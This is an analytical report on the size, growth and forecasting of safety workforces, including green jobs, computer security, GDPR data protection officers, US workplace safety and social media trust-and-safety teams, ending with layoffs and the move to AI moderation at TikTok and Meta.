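The broadest official American count of green jobs comes from a Bureau of Labor Statistics survey of about 120,000 workplaces. The bureau defined these as jobs in businesses whose goods or services benefit the environment or conserve natural resources, and counted 3.4 million in 2011, or 2.6 percent of employment. They included jobs at nuclear power stations, hybrid car factories, charter bus companies and shops selling used goods.

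Many businesses earn only part of their revenue from green products. In an article on its methods, the Bureau of Labor Statistics gives the example of a workplace where that share is 70 percent. The bureau would count 70 percent of the staff there as green, whatever their jobs, so a receptionist would add as much to the total as an engineer.

The bureau also counted workers by task in a separate survey, quoted in beSpacific's *Three-quarters of businesses used at least one green technology or practice*. It found that 854,700 people spent more than half their time on technologies and practices that reduce their own workplace's environmental impact. More than a quarter of them worked in cleaning, grounds maintenance or repairs.

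| Who counts | Number in the US, 2011 |
|---|---|
| Everyone at a workplace with any green revenue | 8.6 million |
| Staff in proportion to green revenue (the official total) | 3.4 million |
| Everyone at wholly green workplaces | 1.9 million |
| People who spend over half their time on greener practices | 854,700 |
| Environmental engineers, environmental scientists and compliance officers at wholly green workplaces | 48,740 |

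The official total is about 70 times the number in the last row, though the ratio is rough because the bureau did not design its surveys for direct comparison. Driving and moving goods, production, construction and repair made up just over half of all jobs at wholly green workplaces. School bus drivers alone held 174,450 of those jobs, more than three times as many as engineers, scientists and compliance officers combined. Most of those drivers would presumably have had the same work if Congress had never passed an environmental law, so the official total also exaggerates how many jobs the statutes created.

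The official total also leaves out many people whom the statutes forced firms to hire. A chemical plant that sells no green products adds nobody to the 3.4 million, even if it employs ten engineers to keep its discharges within its permit limits. For the same reason, the last row of the table undercounts the three occupations. But even if the true number were five times the table's figure, the official total would still be 14 times larger.

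Europe's figures have a similar mix. Eurostat's *Environmental economy* (2026) counts work whose purpose is to prevent or clean up pollution or to preserve natural resources. This includes making electric cars. The total rose from 3.6 million full-time equivalents in 2014 to 5.8 million in 2023. Waste management accounted for 1.3 million of these, renewable energy and energy efficiency for 1.0 million, and wastewater for 0.6 million.

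Construction employs more environmental workers than any other industry. Their number grew from 0.7 million to 1.6 million over the period, according to Cyprus Mail's *EU green economy employment continues to grow* (2026), and this growth was about two fifths of the total increase in environmental jobs. Eurostat attributes the growth in renewable energy and efficient building partly to higher oil and gas prices, so environmental law was not the only cause.

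Sources disagree on how fast Europe's environmental workforce grew. Eurostat gives an average of 4.4 percent a year, EUbusiness' *Green jobs in EU grow by 2.2 million over last decade* gives 5.5 percent and Cyprus Mail gives 6 percent. All three use the same years and totals, which imply about 5.4 percent. Eurostat also seems to have revised the series. The European Environment Agency's *Employment in the environmental goods and services sector* (2023) reported an increase of 956,000 full-time equivalents, or 23 percent, between 2010 and 2020. That implies about 4.2 million in 2010, well above the current figure for 2014.

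Broad and narrow counts can move in opposite directions. American green jobs grew by 4.9 percent between 2010 and 2011, four times as fast as overall employment. Construction gained 101,932 green jobs, partly because more new buildings had to meet green standards. State governments, which do much of the permitting and inspection, lost 7,685 green jobs. The bureau's survey produced only two years of results before budget cuts ended it in 2013.

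The permitting law of December 2026 could have the same effect on a larger scale. Senator Martin Heinrich, who helped write it, cites a forecast from the Solar Energy Industries Association, reported by Utah Public Radio, that wind and solar power will supply 37.4 percent of American electricity in 2035, compared with 19.6 percent under the old rules. The solar industry stands to gain from the law, so its forecast may be optimistic. But if the law speeds up building, it could create many thousands of green jobs while reducing the number of people who assess the new projects' effects on the surrounding land.

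## How accurate were earlier forecasts of safety staffing?

Several forecasts of safety staffing have passed their target dates, though nobody can check the solar industry's until 2035. The best documented ones concern computer security, data protection and American workplace safety. Two of the organizations that made them sell certificates to workers in the field, and the third is a government institute that pays for training, so all three had some reason to hope for large numbers. Some of the forecasts were still much too low.

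### How computer security became an occupation

In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a program that copied itself between computers on the early internet. A flaw made it copy itself far too often, and thousands of machines slowed until they were unusable. Nobody had the job of coordinating a response, so administrators at universities and laboratories worked out a fix by telephone and email. Within weeks the US Defense Department's research agency was funding a response team at Carnegie Mellon University, and other governments and large companies later set up their own.

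ISC2, a non-profit that certifies security specialists, was founded in 1989 and introduced its main certificate, the Certified Information Systems Security Professional (CISSP), in 1994. In 1995, after hackers had moved about $10 million out of its customers' accounts, Citicorp hired Steve Katz, who is often called the first chief information security officer. By 2004 such executives made up more than 10 percent of respondents to ISC2's first worldwide survey, according to Government Technology's *Study: Information Security Workforce to Reach 2.1 Million Worldwide by 2008* (2004).

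In information security, as in health physics, an association came first and a voluntary examination followed. Some employers then required a certificate, which had part of the effect of a licensing law. *The 2013 (ISC)2 Global Information Security Workforce Study* (Suby, 2013) found that 46 percent of respondents, and 84 percent of those in government defence, worked for organisations with this requirement. ISC2's own members made up two thirds of the sample, so the share in the whole workforce was probably lower.

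### Forecasts for computer security

The market research firm IDC made the first worldwide forecast for ISC2 in 2004. It estimated that 1.3 million people worked in information security and expected 2.1 million by 2008, a growth rate of 13.7 percent a year from 2003. IDC had invited 40,000 professionals to take a survey and analysed 5,371 responses, nearly half from people at organisations with revenue of $1 billion or more. Such a sample can show what large employers are doing but provides little information about small firms, so much of the worldwide total must have come from other research.

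The consultancy Frost & Sullivan then took over the survey. It estimated the workforce at 1.66 million in 2007 and forecast 2.7 million by 2012 (Redmond Magazine, *Information Security Set for Explosive Growth*, 2008). Three years later it estimated 2.28 million for 2010 and forecast 4.24 million for 2015 (SecurityInfoWatch, 2011).

| Forecast | Starting figure | Forecast figure | Forecast growth per year | Later estimate for the target year |
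|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDC, 2004 | 1.3 million in 2004 | 2.1 million in 2008 | 13.7% | About 1.85 million |
| Frost & Sullivan, 2008 | 1.66 million in 2007 | 2.7 million in 2012 | 10% | 2.87 million |
| Frost & Sullivan, 2011 | 2.28 million in 2010 | 4.24 million in 2015 | 13.2% | None on the same basis |

The figure of 1.85 million assumes steady growth between Frost & Sullivan's estimates for 2007 and 2010. On that assumption, IDC's forecast was 14 percent too high, and only about two thirds of the growth it expected had happened by 2008. IDC's forecast for Europe was further off. Leyden (2004) reported in *Boom times ahead for IT security profession* that IDC expected about 680,000 security workers in Europe by 2008. Frost & Sullivan later estimated that Europe, the Middle East and Africa combined had only 617,000 in 2010.

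Frost & Sullivan's 2008 forecast was only 6 percent below the 2.87 million workers it later gave as its best estimate for 2012. The company produced both figures, so the comparison is not an independent test of the forecast. It drew the 2012 estimate from surveys, outside sources and its own research, and nobody had counted the workers independently.

By 2013 the firm had cut its forecast for 2015 from 4.24 million to 3.97 million. Suby explained that the new method gave more weight to how staffing moves with worldwide spending on security products. The revised forecast still had the workforce growing by more than 11 percent a year, to 4.9 million in 2017. This seems ambitious given the survey's answers. Only 30 percent of respondents expected their organisation to spend more on security staff in the coming year, while 12 percent expected cuts and the rest expected no change. If all the organisations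 were the same size and the cuts averaged 10 percent, the expanding organisations would have had to grow by more than 40 percent in one year to meet Suby's forecast. Firms hiring security staff for the first time could have made up some of the difference.

No one can say how far off the forecast for 2015 was, because the way of counting changed. In 2018 ISC2 widened its survey to include IT staff who spend at least a quarter of their time on security (*Cybersecurity Professionals Focus on Developing New Skills as Workforce Gap Widens*, 2018). Security Magazine's *Study reveals cybersecurity workforce has grown to 3.5 million globally* (2020) reported that the 2020 workforce of 3.5 million was 700,000 larger than the year before, which implies 2.8 million in 2019. That is slightly fewer than Frost & Sullivan's figure for 2012, even though the 2012 figure used a narrower definition and demand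 for security had plainly grown in the seven years between.

Either Frost & Sullivan's earlier totals were much too high or ISC2's 2019 total was much too low. Frost & Sullivan's 4.9 million for 2017 and ISC2's 2.8 million for 2019 differ by far more than the error in either of the forecasts that can be checked. A 25 percent rise in 2020, the first year of the pandemic, is also hard to explain by hiring alone.

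ISC2 describes its more recent method in *Global Cybersecurity Workforce Prepares for an AI-Driven World* (2024). It starts with the United States, where it combines survey answers about the size of security teams with official counts of businesses by size. It then adjusts outside estimates, such as the Bureau of Labor Statistics' count of security analysts, and extends the trend from previous years. ISC2 uses the American result as the baseline for other countries, most of which have no reliable figures of their own. The total excludes China and India for lack of data. The 2024 estimate was 5,468,173 workers, which is much more precise than the method can support.

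Growth over the whole period comes from the formula

yearly growth = (final number ÷ starting number)^(1 ÷ years) − 1

The security workforce grew from 1.3 million in 2004 to about 5.46 million in 2023, an average of 7.8 percent a year. It grew by just 0.1 percent in 2024, which lowers the average to 7.4 percent. The forecasters had expected between 10 and 14 percent. A difference of a few points matters little over four years, but it compounds. IDC's forecast ended in 2008, but extending its 13.7 percent growth rate to 2024 would give about 17 million security workers, three times ISC2's estimate.

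Even 7.4 percent a year may be too high, because the later counts include many people who work on security for only part of the week. Among ISC2's respondents in 2024, 19 percent spent all their working time on security and about a third spent less than half. The average was about 63 percent, based on the midpoint of each range in the survey. If the whole workforce was similar, 5.47 million people did the work of about 3.4 million full-time workers. If the 1.3 million people of 2004 all worked on security full time, as IDC's respondents apparently did, the amount of security work grew by closer to 5 percent a year.

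### The workforce gap

ISC2 became better known for another number, the workforce gap. This is the number of security workers organisations say they need, minus the number available. By 2024 ISC2 was calculating it like this:

gap = (jobs employers want over the next 12 months − current workers) − (people entering the field − people leaving it)

Suppose a country has 100,000 security workers and its employers say they need 150,000. If 12,000 people enter the field over the next year and 4,000 leave, the gap will shrink from 50,000 to 42,000. But suppose a recession begins during that year and employers freeze most hiring, so only 2,000 people enter the field while 4,000 leave. If employers still say they need 150,000 workers, the gap will grow to 52,000, even though it has become much harder to get a job.

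Something like this happened in 2024, when a quarter of ISC2's respondents reported layoffs in their security departments and 37 percent reported budget cuts. The workforce hardly grew, while the gap rose by 19 percent to 4.76 million. Respondents named lack of budget as the main cause of their shortages. ISC2 warned that the gap was not an estimate of job openings, and a student who read it that way would have been badly misled. ISC2 argued that an organisation needs the same protection even when the money runs out. That is reasonable, but it means the gap measures how many people security staff think their employers should hire, and forecasters need to know how many employers will hire.

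The gap also changed too much from year to year to be a good guide to training needs. It was 2.93 million in 2018, 4.07 million in 2019 and 3.12 million in 2020. The 2018 figure came from a survey of about 1,450 people, and almost three quarters of the global gap was in the Asia-Pacific region. Between 2020 and 2024 the estimated workforce grew by almost 2 million, enough to fill more than 60 percent of the 2020 gap, yet the gap was about 50 percent larger in 2024. Changes in method may explain some of this. Comparing the gap with the workforce is also risky, because in 2024 ISC2 counted China and India in its estimate of the gap but not in its estimate of the workforce.

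In 2025 ISC2 stopped publishing its estimate of the workforce gap. *Cybersecurity Professionals Navigate Evolving Workplaces While Seizing New Opportunities* (2025) explains that respondents in the two latest surveys considered a shortage of skills more serious than a shortage of staff. The share who reported critical or significant skills needs rose from 44 to 59 percent in a year, while the share who thought their team was the right size rose from 30 to 34 percent. ISC2 also gave no total for the workforce that year.

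The explanation fits the survey results. But respondents still reported staff shortages, and a third said their organisation couldn't afford enough people, so ISC2 could have kept calculating the gap. The change also suits an organisation that sells training and certificates, since employers can buy courses for existing staff even during a hiring freeze.

### Data protection officers

The forecast for data protection officers was easier to check, because many of them must be registered with a public authority. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, requires some organisations to appoint an officer who advises on the law, trains staff and deals with the regulator. The duty applies to public authorities and to companies whose core activities involve monitoring people or using sensitive data, such as health records, "on a large scale".

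In 2016 the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), which certifies people for this work, estimated that the regulation would require at least 28,000 officers. It built the figure up from official statistics and a series of assumptions:

| Group | Assumption | Officers |
|---|---|---|
| Large non-financial companies in the EU | Every company with at least 5,000 employees, every large information and communication company, and up to half of large companies in three other sectors | 11,790 |
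| Financial institutions | All of them | 7,226 |
| Life insurers | All of them | 535 |
| US companies | Most of those in Safe Harbor, a scheme for transferring Europeans' data to the United States | About 4,500 |
| Public bodies in the EU | 19,000 agencies, with one officer for every five | About 4,000 |

"Large" here means having more than 250 employees. The IAPP left out all smaller companies to be cautious, although it acknowledged that many would need an officer. It described the total as the number required in Europe alone, but about 4,500 of the posts were at American companies, so its estimate for the EU was about 23,500.

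Later that year the IAPP raised the total to 75,000 worldwide. In *Study: GDPR's global reach to require at least 75,000 DPOs worldwide*, Pfeifle and Heimes doubled the American figure to 9,000 because only half of the companies that expected to comply had been in Safe Harbor. The United States accounted for 17.1 percent of the EU's foreign trade. Dividing 9,000 by 0.171 gives about 52,600 officers for all the EU's trading partners, and adding the EU's own 23,500 gives roughly the published total. This calculation assumes that a country's trade with Europe shows how much personal data its companies handle. On that basis Russia needed almost three times as many officers as India, even though India had a large industry processing data for foreign companies.

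In *Study: An estimated 500K organizations have registered DPOs across Europe*, Fennessy (2019) estimated that about 500,000 organisations had registered a data protection officer a year after the regulation took effect. Authorities in 12 countries had received at least 376,306 registrations, and Fennessy, who worked for the IAPP, estimated the rest from the number of companies in each remaining country. She acknowledged that the earlier forecast was far too low. She compared the 500,000 with the worldwide forecast of 75,000, but the forecast for Europe was about 23,500. Taken at face value, the European forecast was too low by a factor of more than 20.

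Two corrections make the error smaller. Germany already required data protection officers before the GDPR and accounted for almost 200,000 of the organisations, which leaves about 300,000 elsewhere. Many organisations also share an officer, often an outside consultant. In France, almost 52,000 organisations had registered an officer, but they shared just under 18,000 officers, about one for every three organisations. If the ratio was the same in the other countries, the 300,000 organisations outside Germany had about 104,000 officers.

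That is still more than four times the forecast for the whole EU, which included Germany. France may not be typical, and if sharing is less common elsewhere, the error would be larger. However, France and Sweden had similar officers before 2018, so some of the 104,000 posts were not new. The IAPP did say "at least", so it was not strictly wrong, but a minimum so far below the actual number would have been of little use to a university planning how many people to train.

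Leaving out small companies caused much of the error. Coverage under the regulation depends on how an organisation uses personal data rather than on its size, so a clinic or an app developer with 30 staff may be covered. The IAPP probably underestimated the public sector as well. Public bodies made up 18 percent of registrations in Ireland and 35 percent in Italy. Similar shares in the other countries outside Germany would mean between 54,000 and 105,000 public bodies, while the IAPP had assumed 19,000 for the entire EU. It reached that figure by dividing 19 million public employees into agencies of 1,000 people each, but public authorities also include village councils with a dozen staff.

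The regulation's vague wording may also have led companies to appoint more officers. Pfeifle and Heimes described a survey in which 80 percent of respondents planned to appoint one, and thought that companies were being cautious. Edelman and Dobbin's account predicts such caution when a law leaves a term like "large scale" undefined.

Far fewer people found new jobs than the number of registrations suggests. In the same survey, four in ten companies planned to give the post to their existing head of privacy, and half planned to choose or train another employee. Fewer than 10 percent expected to hire from outside or use a law firm or consultancy. The respondents were already in contact with the IAPP, so other companies, with no privacy staff to promote, may have needed more outside help. If the survey was right, though, only about 10,000 of the 104,000 officers outside Germany came from outside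 their organisations. Fennessy wrote that hundreds of thousands of privacy professionals had jobs tied to the regulation, but registrations alone can't support that claim because they don't show how many hours an officer spends on data protection or how many colleagues help.

### Hires and graduates in workplace safety

In a survey that McAdams and colleagues conducted for NIOSH in 2011, employers of about 48,000 safety and health professionals expected to hire just over 25,000 more in the next five years. The universities surveyed expected just under 13,000 graduates in the same period. NIOSH put the number of graduates at about 12,000, according to *More SH professionals needed, NIOSH says* (2011), and its director, John Howard, called the results "troubling".

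The comparison is less alarming than it looks, because it sets hires against graduates, and one vacancy can lead to several hires. If a safety manager retires from a steelworks, the steelworks might hire a replacement from a paper mill, the mill might hire one from a hospital, and the hospital might hire a new graduate. Employers would have made three hires, but the country would have needed only one graduate. McAdams and colleagues acknowledged that many of the 25,000 posts would probably go to people already in the field or to people without safety training, and that they didn't know how many. They still concluded that the country needed more graduates.

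Critics in the American trade press attacked the forecast for different reasons. Leemann (2012), in *The workforce numbers game*, calculated that employers expected to replace or add 56 percent of their safety and hygiene staff within five years, which he called unprecedented. He also doubted that the person who answered the survey for a workplace could know how many people it would hire by 2015. Only 34.5 percent of employers responded. *Does industry value safety*, an article in ISHN, suggested that employers would look irresponsible if they admitted to having no hiring plans, and noted that almost two thirds of those surveyed had not tried to recruit a safety professional in the previous two years. Markiewicz pointed out that the survey covered only the nine disciplines in which NIOSH pays for training, and suggested that it may have served its purpose, which was to show a need for more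 training money.

Some of these criticisms are weaker than they look. Leemann's 56 percent over five years is about 11 percent a year, which is close to a more recent Bureau of Labor Statistics forecast. The Bureau expects about 17,200 openings a year for health and safety specialists and technicians, or roughly one for every ten jobs, mostly to replace people who leave. Employers' plans were also no more ambitious than their recent hiring efforts. About a third had tried to hire a safety professional in the previous two years, and 39 percent expected to hire a health or safety professional in the next five.

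Leemann's figures seem to imply that the workforce would grow very little, although people read his survey as proof of a coming shortage. Employers expected 10 percent of safety professionals and a smaller share of hygienists to retire or leave within a year. Leemann extended this to five years and got about 18,000 departures, compared with about 20,000 hires in the two fields. The workforce of 36,000 would therefore have grown by only about 2,000, or just over 1 percent a year. His estimate of departures is probably too high, because people over 60 who retire in one year can't retire again in the next.

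Employment then grew quickly. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2011* (2011) lists 57,950 health and safety specialists, and its companion page lists 11,090 technicians, for a total of about 69,000. By 2016 the two groups held 101,800 jobs, according to *Job Outlook for Occupational Health and Safety Specialists and Technicians* on CareerPlanner, a careers site that reproduces the bureau's figures. That is a 47 percent increase in five years, though the 2016 total may come from a different series that also includes the self-employed. Counts of specialists alone are easier to compare, and the bureau's count reached 95,960 in May 2020, which is growth of 5.8 percent a year since 2011.

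Unlike the survey's categories, the bureau's include inspectors, environmental protection officers and people without a relevant degree. But if the professionals in the survey increased at a similar rate, employers needed between 15,000 and 23,000 extra people by 2016, before replacing anyone who left. They probably hired more than the 25,000 they had expected, so critics who thought that number too high were most likely wrong. NIOSH's worry about graduates looks mistaken too, because universities expected to produce only 13,000 and employers still found the staff. Many recruits must have come from other jobs, like those already doing safety work without a degree in the subject.

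### Why the forecasts went wrong

The forecasters' errors did not consistently favour their interests. A body that sells certificates gains if students and employers expect demand to soar. The IAPP recommended its own certificates after giving its estimate of 28,000, but that estimate was far too low. Frost & Sullivan's 2008 forecast for ISC2 was also slightly low, while its 2011 forecast was probably too high. Interest seems to have had more influence on which numbers the organisations promoted. ISC2 published a gap that could grow during layoffs, and NIOSH drew attention to a shortfall of graduates although McAdams and colleagues could not say how many graduates employers would want.

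The Bureau of Labor Statistics made one of the largest errors, though it had no commercial interest in the forecast. Its *Occupational Health and Safety Specialists* predicted that employment would grow 9 percent between 2010 and 2020, slower than the average for all occupations. The bureau had counted 57,520 specialists in May 2010, a figure Leemann quotes, so the forecast implied about 5,000 more. The actual increase was about 38,000, more than seven times as large. Changes in how the bureau classifies occupations may account for some of the difference, but probably not all of it.

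Forecasts based on employers' hiring plans were not always too high. American safety employers seem to have hired more people than they said they would. Surveys misled readers mainly when they asked how many staff employers needed, as ISC2's did, because employers can report needing staff they have no budget to hire. It would be better to ask how many posts employers have funded for next year, though few could answer that for the next five years.

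The largest error came from misjudging which companies the law would require to appoint an officer. The IAPP assumed that no small companies would need one because that seemed cautious, but anyone who relied on this assumption to decide how many officers to train risked training too few. The IAPP could have reduced the error with information it already had. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, publishes the number of small companies as well as large ones, so the IAPP could have estimated the demand if 1 percent of small companies needed an officer, then if 5 percent did, and published the range.

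Confusing posts with people pushed the results the other way. It made the growth in data protection look larger than it was, because one French consultant could appear in the register dozens of times. In computer security, counting everyone who spent a quarter of the week on the subject had a similar effect. A forecaster can avoid this by stating whether a number means posts, people or full-time equivalents, and by using the same definition to check the forecast in the target year. The Bureau of Labor Statistics kept roughly the same definition, so its error is easy to see. ISC2's forecast for 2015 can't be checked in the same way, mainly because nobody knows how many security workers there were that year.

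## How large do safety workforces get, how fast do they grow, and when do they shrink?

Safety workforces range from a few thousand American health physicists to more than five million computer security workers worldwide. The table below compares the cases so far and adds commercial aviation and the "trust and safety" staff who write and enforce the rules of social media platforms.

| Field | Wide use of the technology | First full-time specialists | First association | First staffing mandate | Latest good count |
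|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boiler inspection, US | 1820s | 1852 | 1919 | None | Over 1,200 at one insurer |
| Factory safety, US | 1870s | About 1905 | 1911 | None covering all factories | 163,700 jobs, 2024 |
| Radiation protection, US | 1896 | 1942 | 1955 | Varies by licence | 3,200 to 7,000 health physicists |
| Commercial aviation, US | Late 1920s | 1926 | 1964 | 1995 | Unclear |
| Environmental protection, US | Before 1900 | Before 1900 | Unclear | None, but laws require permits | 48,740 in three occupations, 2011 (too low) |
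| Computer security, world | 1980s | 1988 | 1989 | 2002, US agencies | 5.5 million, 2024 |
| Data protection, EU | 1970s | Late 1970s | Late 1970s | 1977, Germany | 500,000 organisations with an officer, 2019 |
| Trust and safety, world | Mid-2000s | Mid-2000s | 2020 | 2022, EU | Unclear, perhaps 40,000 each at two companies |

American aviation had safety inspectors almost from the start. In 1926, when airlines carried very few passengers, Congress told the Department of Commerce to license pilots and inspect aircraft. The industry had asked for the law because it thought public fear of flying was holding back business. Accident investigators founded their own society in 1964. In December 1995, the Federal Aviation Administration issued a rule requiring scheduled airlines to have a director of safety. The size of the whole workforce is unclear because airlines, manufacturers and the government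 all employ safety staff, often under other titles.

Boilers and factory machines were in wide use for about 30 years before anyone worked on their safety full time, and radiation was in wide use for 46 years before anyone did. Aviation, computer security, data protection and social media had specialists within a few years. The time from the first specialists to the first association ranges from almost zero in data protection to 67 years in boiler inspection, with a median of 13 years. Seven cases with such a wide range can't support a precise forecast.

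Many of the dates also depend on judgement. The 46 years for radiation are counted from the first medical X-rays, but the first nuclear reactor started up in December 1942, the same year that health physics began. Counting from the 1960s, when large businesses already used computers, would add about 20 years to the wait for computer security specialists. Massachusetts had factory inspectors in 1867, but the table counts only factories' own specialists. Founding dates of associations are easier to check, but choosing which association to count still takes judgement. The boiler inspectors' association of 1919, for example, consisted of chief inspectors from states and cities.

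### Compound growth and sudden jumps

The cases suggest two patterns of growth. In the first, the workforce grows with the technology:

safety staff = units of technology × staff per unit

If the number of boilers grows by 5 percent a year and the number of inspectors per boiler by 2 percent, the number of inspectors grows by 7.1 percent (1.05 × 1.02 = 1.071). Young fields can grow much faster. The number of boilers that the insurer Hartford inspected in a month grew by about 17 percent a year between 1869 and 1889. Membership of the Health Physics Society also grew by about 17 percent a year in its first decade. At that rate a workforce doubles every four and a half years. The number of American workplace safety specialists, a much older occupation, grew by 5.8 percent a year between 2011 and 2020, a rate at which it doubles every twelve years.

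Growth slows when most organisations already have the post. According to Cybersecurity Ventures' *2026 CISO Report*, the share of Fortune 500 companies with a full-time chief information security officer rose from 70 percent in 2018 to 100 percent in 2021. It estimates that the number of these executives worldwide grew from 32,000 in 2023 to 35,000 in 2026, or only about 3 percent a year.

In the second pattern, a law requires organisations to fill a post, and the workforce jumps:

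new posts = organisations covered × posts per organisation × share without one

new people = new posts ÷ posts per person

Suppose a law requires each of 60,000 organisations to have one safety officer, and 30 percent already do. The law creates 42,000 posts. If many of these posts go to consultants, and each new officer serves three organisations on average, the law adds 14,000 people to the workforce. After that, the workforce grows only as fast as the number of organisations.

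The next table compares two invented fields that both start with 10,000 people. The first grows by 8 percent a year. The second grows by 2 percent a year, but this law takes effect in year 5.

| Year | Compound growth | Jump from a law |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 5 | 14,700 | 25,000 |
| 10 | 21,600 | 27,600 |
| 15 | 31,700 | 30,500 |
| 20 | 46,600 | 33,700 |

The field with the law is larger for almost a decade, and then the other field overtakes it. The other field grows 54 percent a year between years 4 and 6. Extending that rate to year 20 would give a forecast of about 10 million people, which is 300 times too high.

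Europe's data protection workforce grew suddenly in 2018, while the computer security workforce has mostly grown gradually. Some fields have grown both ways. For example, the Environmental Protection Agency's staff doubled within two years of its opening, then grew more slowly for the rest of the decade.

### When a staffing ratio is a good guide

Forecasters can estimate a workforce by multiplying the expected number of reactors or employees by a staffing ratio, but only if the ratio stays roughly the same. Even in an established industry, it can change quickly when owners look for savings. POWER's *Benchmarking Nuclear Plant Staffing* reports that average staffing at American nuclear plants changed by less than 1 percent between 2004 and 2008. Staffing had fallen by a third or more since 2000, so most of that cut must have come before 2004.

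Radiation protection staff are a small part of a nuclear plant's workforce. When a French team visited the two-reactor Braidwood plant in Illinois in October 2009, it had about 800 people on site. *Benchmarking Visit at the Braidwood Nuclear Power Plant* (Bataille, Schieber and colleagues, 2010) reports about 50 radiation protection staff, or 25 per reactor. That is reasonably close to the national average of 28 permanent staff per reactor implied by the Health Physics Society's 2004 survey.

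The same ratio would work badly for France because radiation staff there have different duties. Braidwood's also clean contaminated equipment and install shielding. Those at the French power company EDF do neither, but they also cover ordinary industrial accidents. Staffing also depends on how many reactors share a site. World Nuclear News' *Staffing levels steady at US plants* gives an average of 0.94 staff of all kinds per megawatt at plants with one reactor and 0.58 at plants with two. At those rates, two 1,000-megawatt reactors would have about 1,160 staff if they shared a site and 1,880 if they did not.

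Corporate security departments, which do work such as guarding buildings, also have fairly stable ratios. A 2021 benchmark in Security Magazine gives one security employee for every 93 employees, or about 1.1 per 100. The magazine's summary of another edition, apparently an earlier one, gives one for every 99, or 1.0 per 100. At these ratios, a company with 10,000 employees would have 108 or 101 security staff.

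Ratios for computer security vary much more. IT Business Edge's *Security Staffing Climbed Sharply in 2011* (2012) cites a 2011 survey of 190 organisations that found about one security worker per 200 employees. Avasant's undated *IT Security Staff Levels Are Declining* says security specialists made up about 1.5 percent of IT staff, a share that had fallen for three years. If one employee in twenty works in IT, a company with 10,000 employees would need 50 security workers by the first ratio and seven or eight by the second. The surveys probably counted different people, since many IT staff do some security work. Employers in a new field have not yet agreed on who does the work or how much of it they need, so a ratio from one year or survey may not apply to the next.

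### The rise of trust and safety

Trust and safety staff decide what users may post, remove illegal or harmful material and investigate abuse. *How to Build a Trust and Safety Team In a Year*, which Maxim, Parecki and Cornett based on their experience at the video-call company Zoom, says such teams are "most often born in a crisis". One early member of Zoom's team recalled that nobody covered the work during a holiday in the spring of 2020.

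Facebook's crisis came after Russia used social media to try to influence voters in the 2016 American election. Facebook (2021) reported that its safety and security staff grew from 10,000 in 2016 to 40,000 in 2021, an average of 32 percent a year. It put its spending over the period at more than $13 billion. The 40,000 included outside contractors who moderated content, according to Arise News' *Facebook Spent $13bn on Safety And Security Since 2016*. Facebook had a reason to count generously, because it published the total days after the Wall Street Journal had used leaked documents to criticise it. Even so, the figures suggest very fast hiring, which no American law had required.

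The field gained a professional body in June 2020, when Cai, Macgillivray and colleagues announced the Trust & Safety Professional Association after two years of preparation (*New organizations dedicated to online trust and safety*, 2020). It could offer training and contacts but had no power over whom the platforms hired or dismissed.

### The cuts from 2022

Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and cut most of its staff. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, used its legal powers to find out what happened to the safety teams. These figures come from eSafety's *Basic Online Safety Expectations* (2024):

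| Twitter staff worldwide | 27 October 2022 | 31 May 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All trust and safety staff | 4,062 | 2,849 | −30% |
| Trust and safety engineers | 279 | 55 | −80% |
| Moderators on Twitter's payroll | 107 | 51 | −52% |
| Contract moderators | 2,613 | 2,305 | −12% |
| Public policy staff | 68 | 15 | −78% |

Twitter kept most of its contract moderators and dismissed most of the engineers who built its safety tools, so the total cut of 30 percent understates how much expertise the company lost. The engineers' more abstract knowledge did not protect them from an owner who wanted less of the work done, though Abbott's theory would suggest that it put them in the stronger position. Such knowledge may still help an occupation win work from its rivals.

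Other companies cut too, but their figures are less clear. The Shorenstein Center's *Information quality may decrease as companies cut back on trust and safety* counts more than 40,000 layoffs at Meta, Twitter and Google, but that total covers jobs of every kind. Google reportedly cut Jigsaw, a unit that builds moderation tools, by at least a third, according to Recruiting News Network's *Tech layoffs shrink trust and safety teams*. By June 2023 the journalist Casey Newton was asking "Have we reached peak trust and safety?", a question that opens Knittel and Menking's review of research on the field, *Bridging Theory & Practice*. Yet Meta's *Preventing election interference* still puts its safety and security workforce at around 40,000, a figure from the company's 2023 report. Either Meta replaced the people it had dismissed or its round number was too imprecise to reflect the cuts.

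TikTok said in February 2025 that it had 40,000 trust and safety professionals, according to Allwork.Space's *TikTok slashes trust and safety team* (2025). That year it dismissed about 300 people in the Netherlands, 150 in Germany and 300 in London, according to infoLibre's *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa*. It made more cuts in Asia and Europe in July 2026, which Lo's *TikTok cuts trust and safety jobs for second straight year* describes as part of a global layoff. In August, TikTok's American business said it was cutting 250 jobs and closing its Nashville office, which housed some of its moderators, according to Outlook Business's *TikTok Cuts 250 Jobs, Closes Nashville Office Amid Global Restructuring* (2026).

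News reports give very different totals for TikTok's job cuts in Dublin. Some said the company would abolish 667 posts. But it also planned to create 320, so about 300 people would leave overall, according to The Irish Times' *TikTok starts offering redundancy agreements to staff in Dublin* (2026). InfoLibre says the 667 posts were 40 percent of TikTok's Irish workforce. Biçer (2026), in *TikTok could cut around 300 jobs in Ireland*, puts that workforce at more than 2,000, which would make the 667 posts a third of it at most.

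The best data come from the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to publish data on their moderation twice a year (European Commission, *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity*, 2026). The number of human moderators TikTok had for the EU fell 41 percent, from 6,354 in October 2024 to 3,738 in the first half of 2026 (Shopifreaks, *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU*, 2026). With 189 million EU users, TikTok now has about 20 moderators per million. If it had no more users than that in 2024, it had at least 34 per million then. Applying the 2024 ratio to the 2026 user count would have overestimated the number of moderators by 70 percent.

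Automation explains much of this later decline. *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026) reports that TikTok removed more than 188 million videos in the second quarter of 2026 and that software detected over 97 percent of them. The rest would still be more than 5 million videos. Meta plans to rely less on outside moderation companies over the next few years as AI takes over repetitive reviews (Meta, 2026). The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* reports that Meta had already given language models about half of the requests that people used to handle. In Meta's tests, the models made 13 percent fewer errors than people. One employee said that the models still removed harmless posts and that the company was moving too fast to supervise them properly. Covalen, Meta's main moderation contractor in Dublin, announced 720 layoffs in the spring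 of 2026, according to infoLibre.

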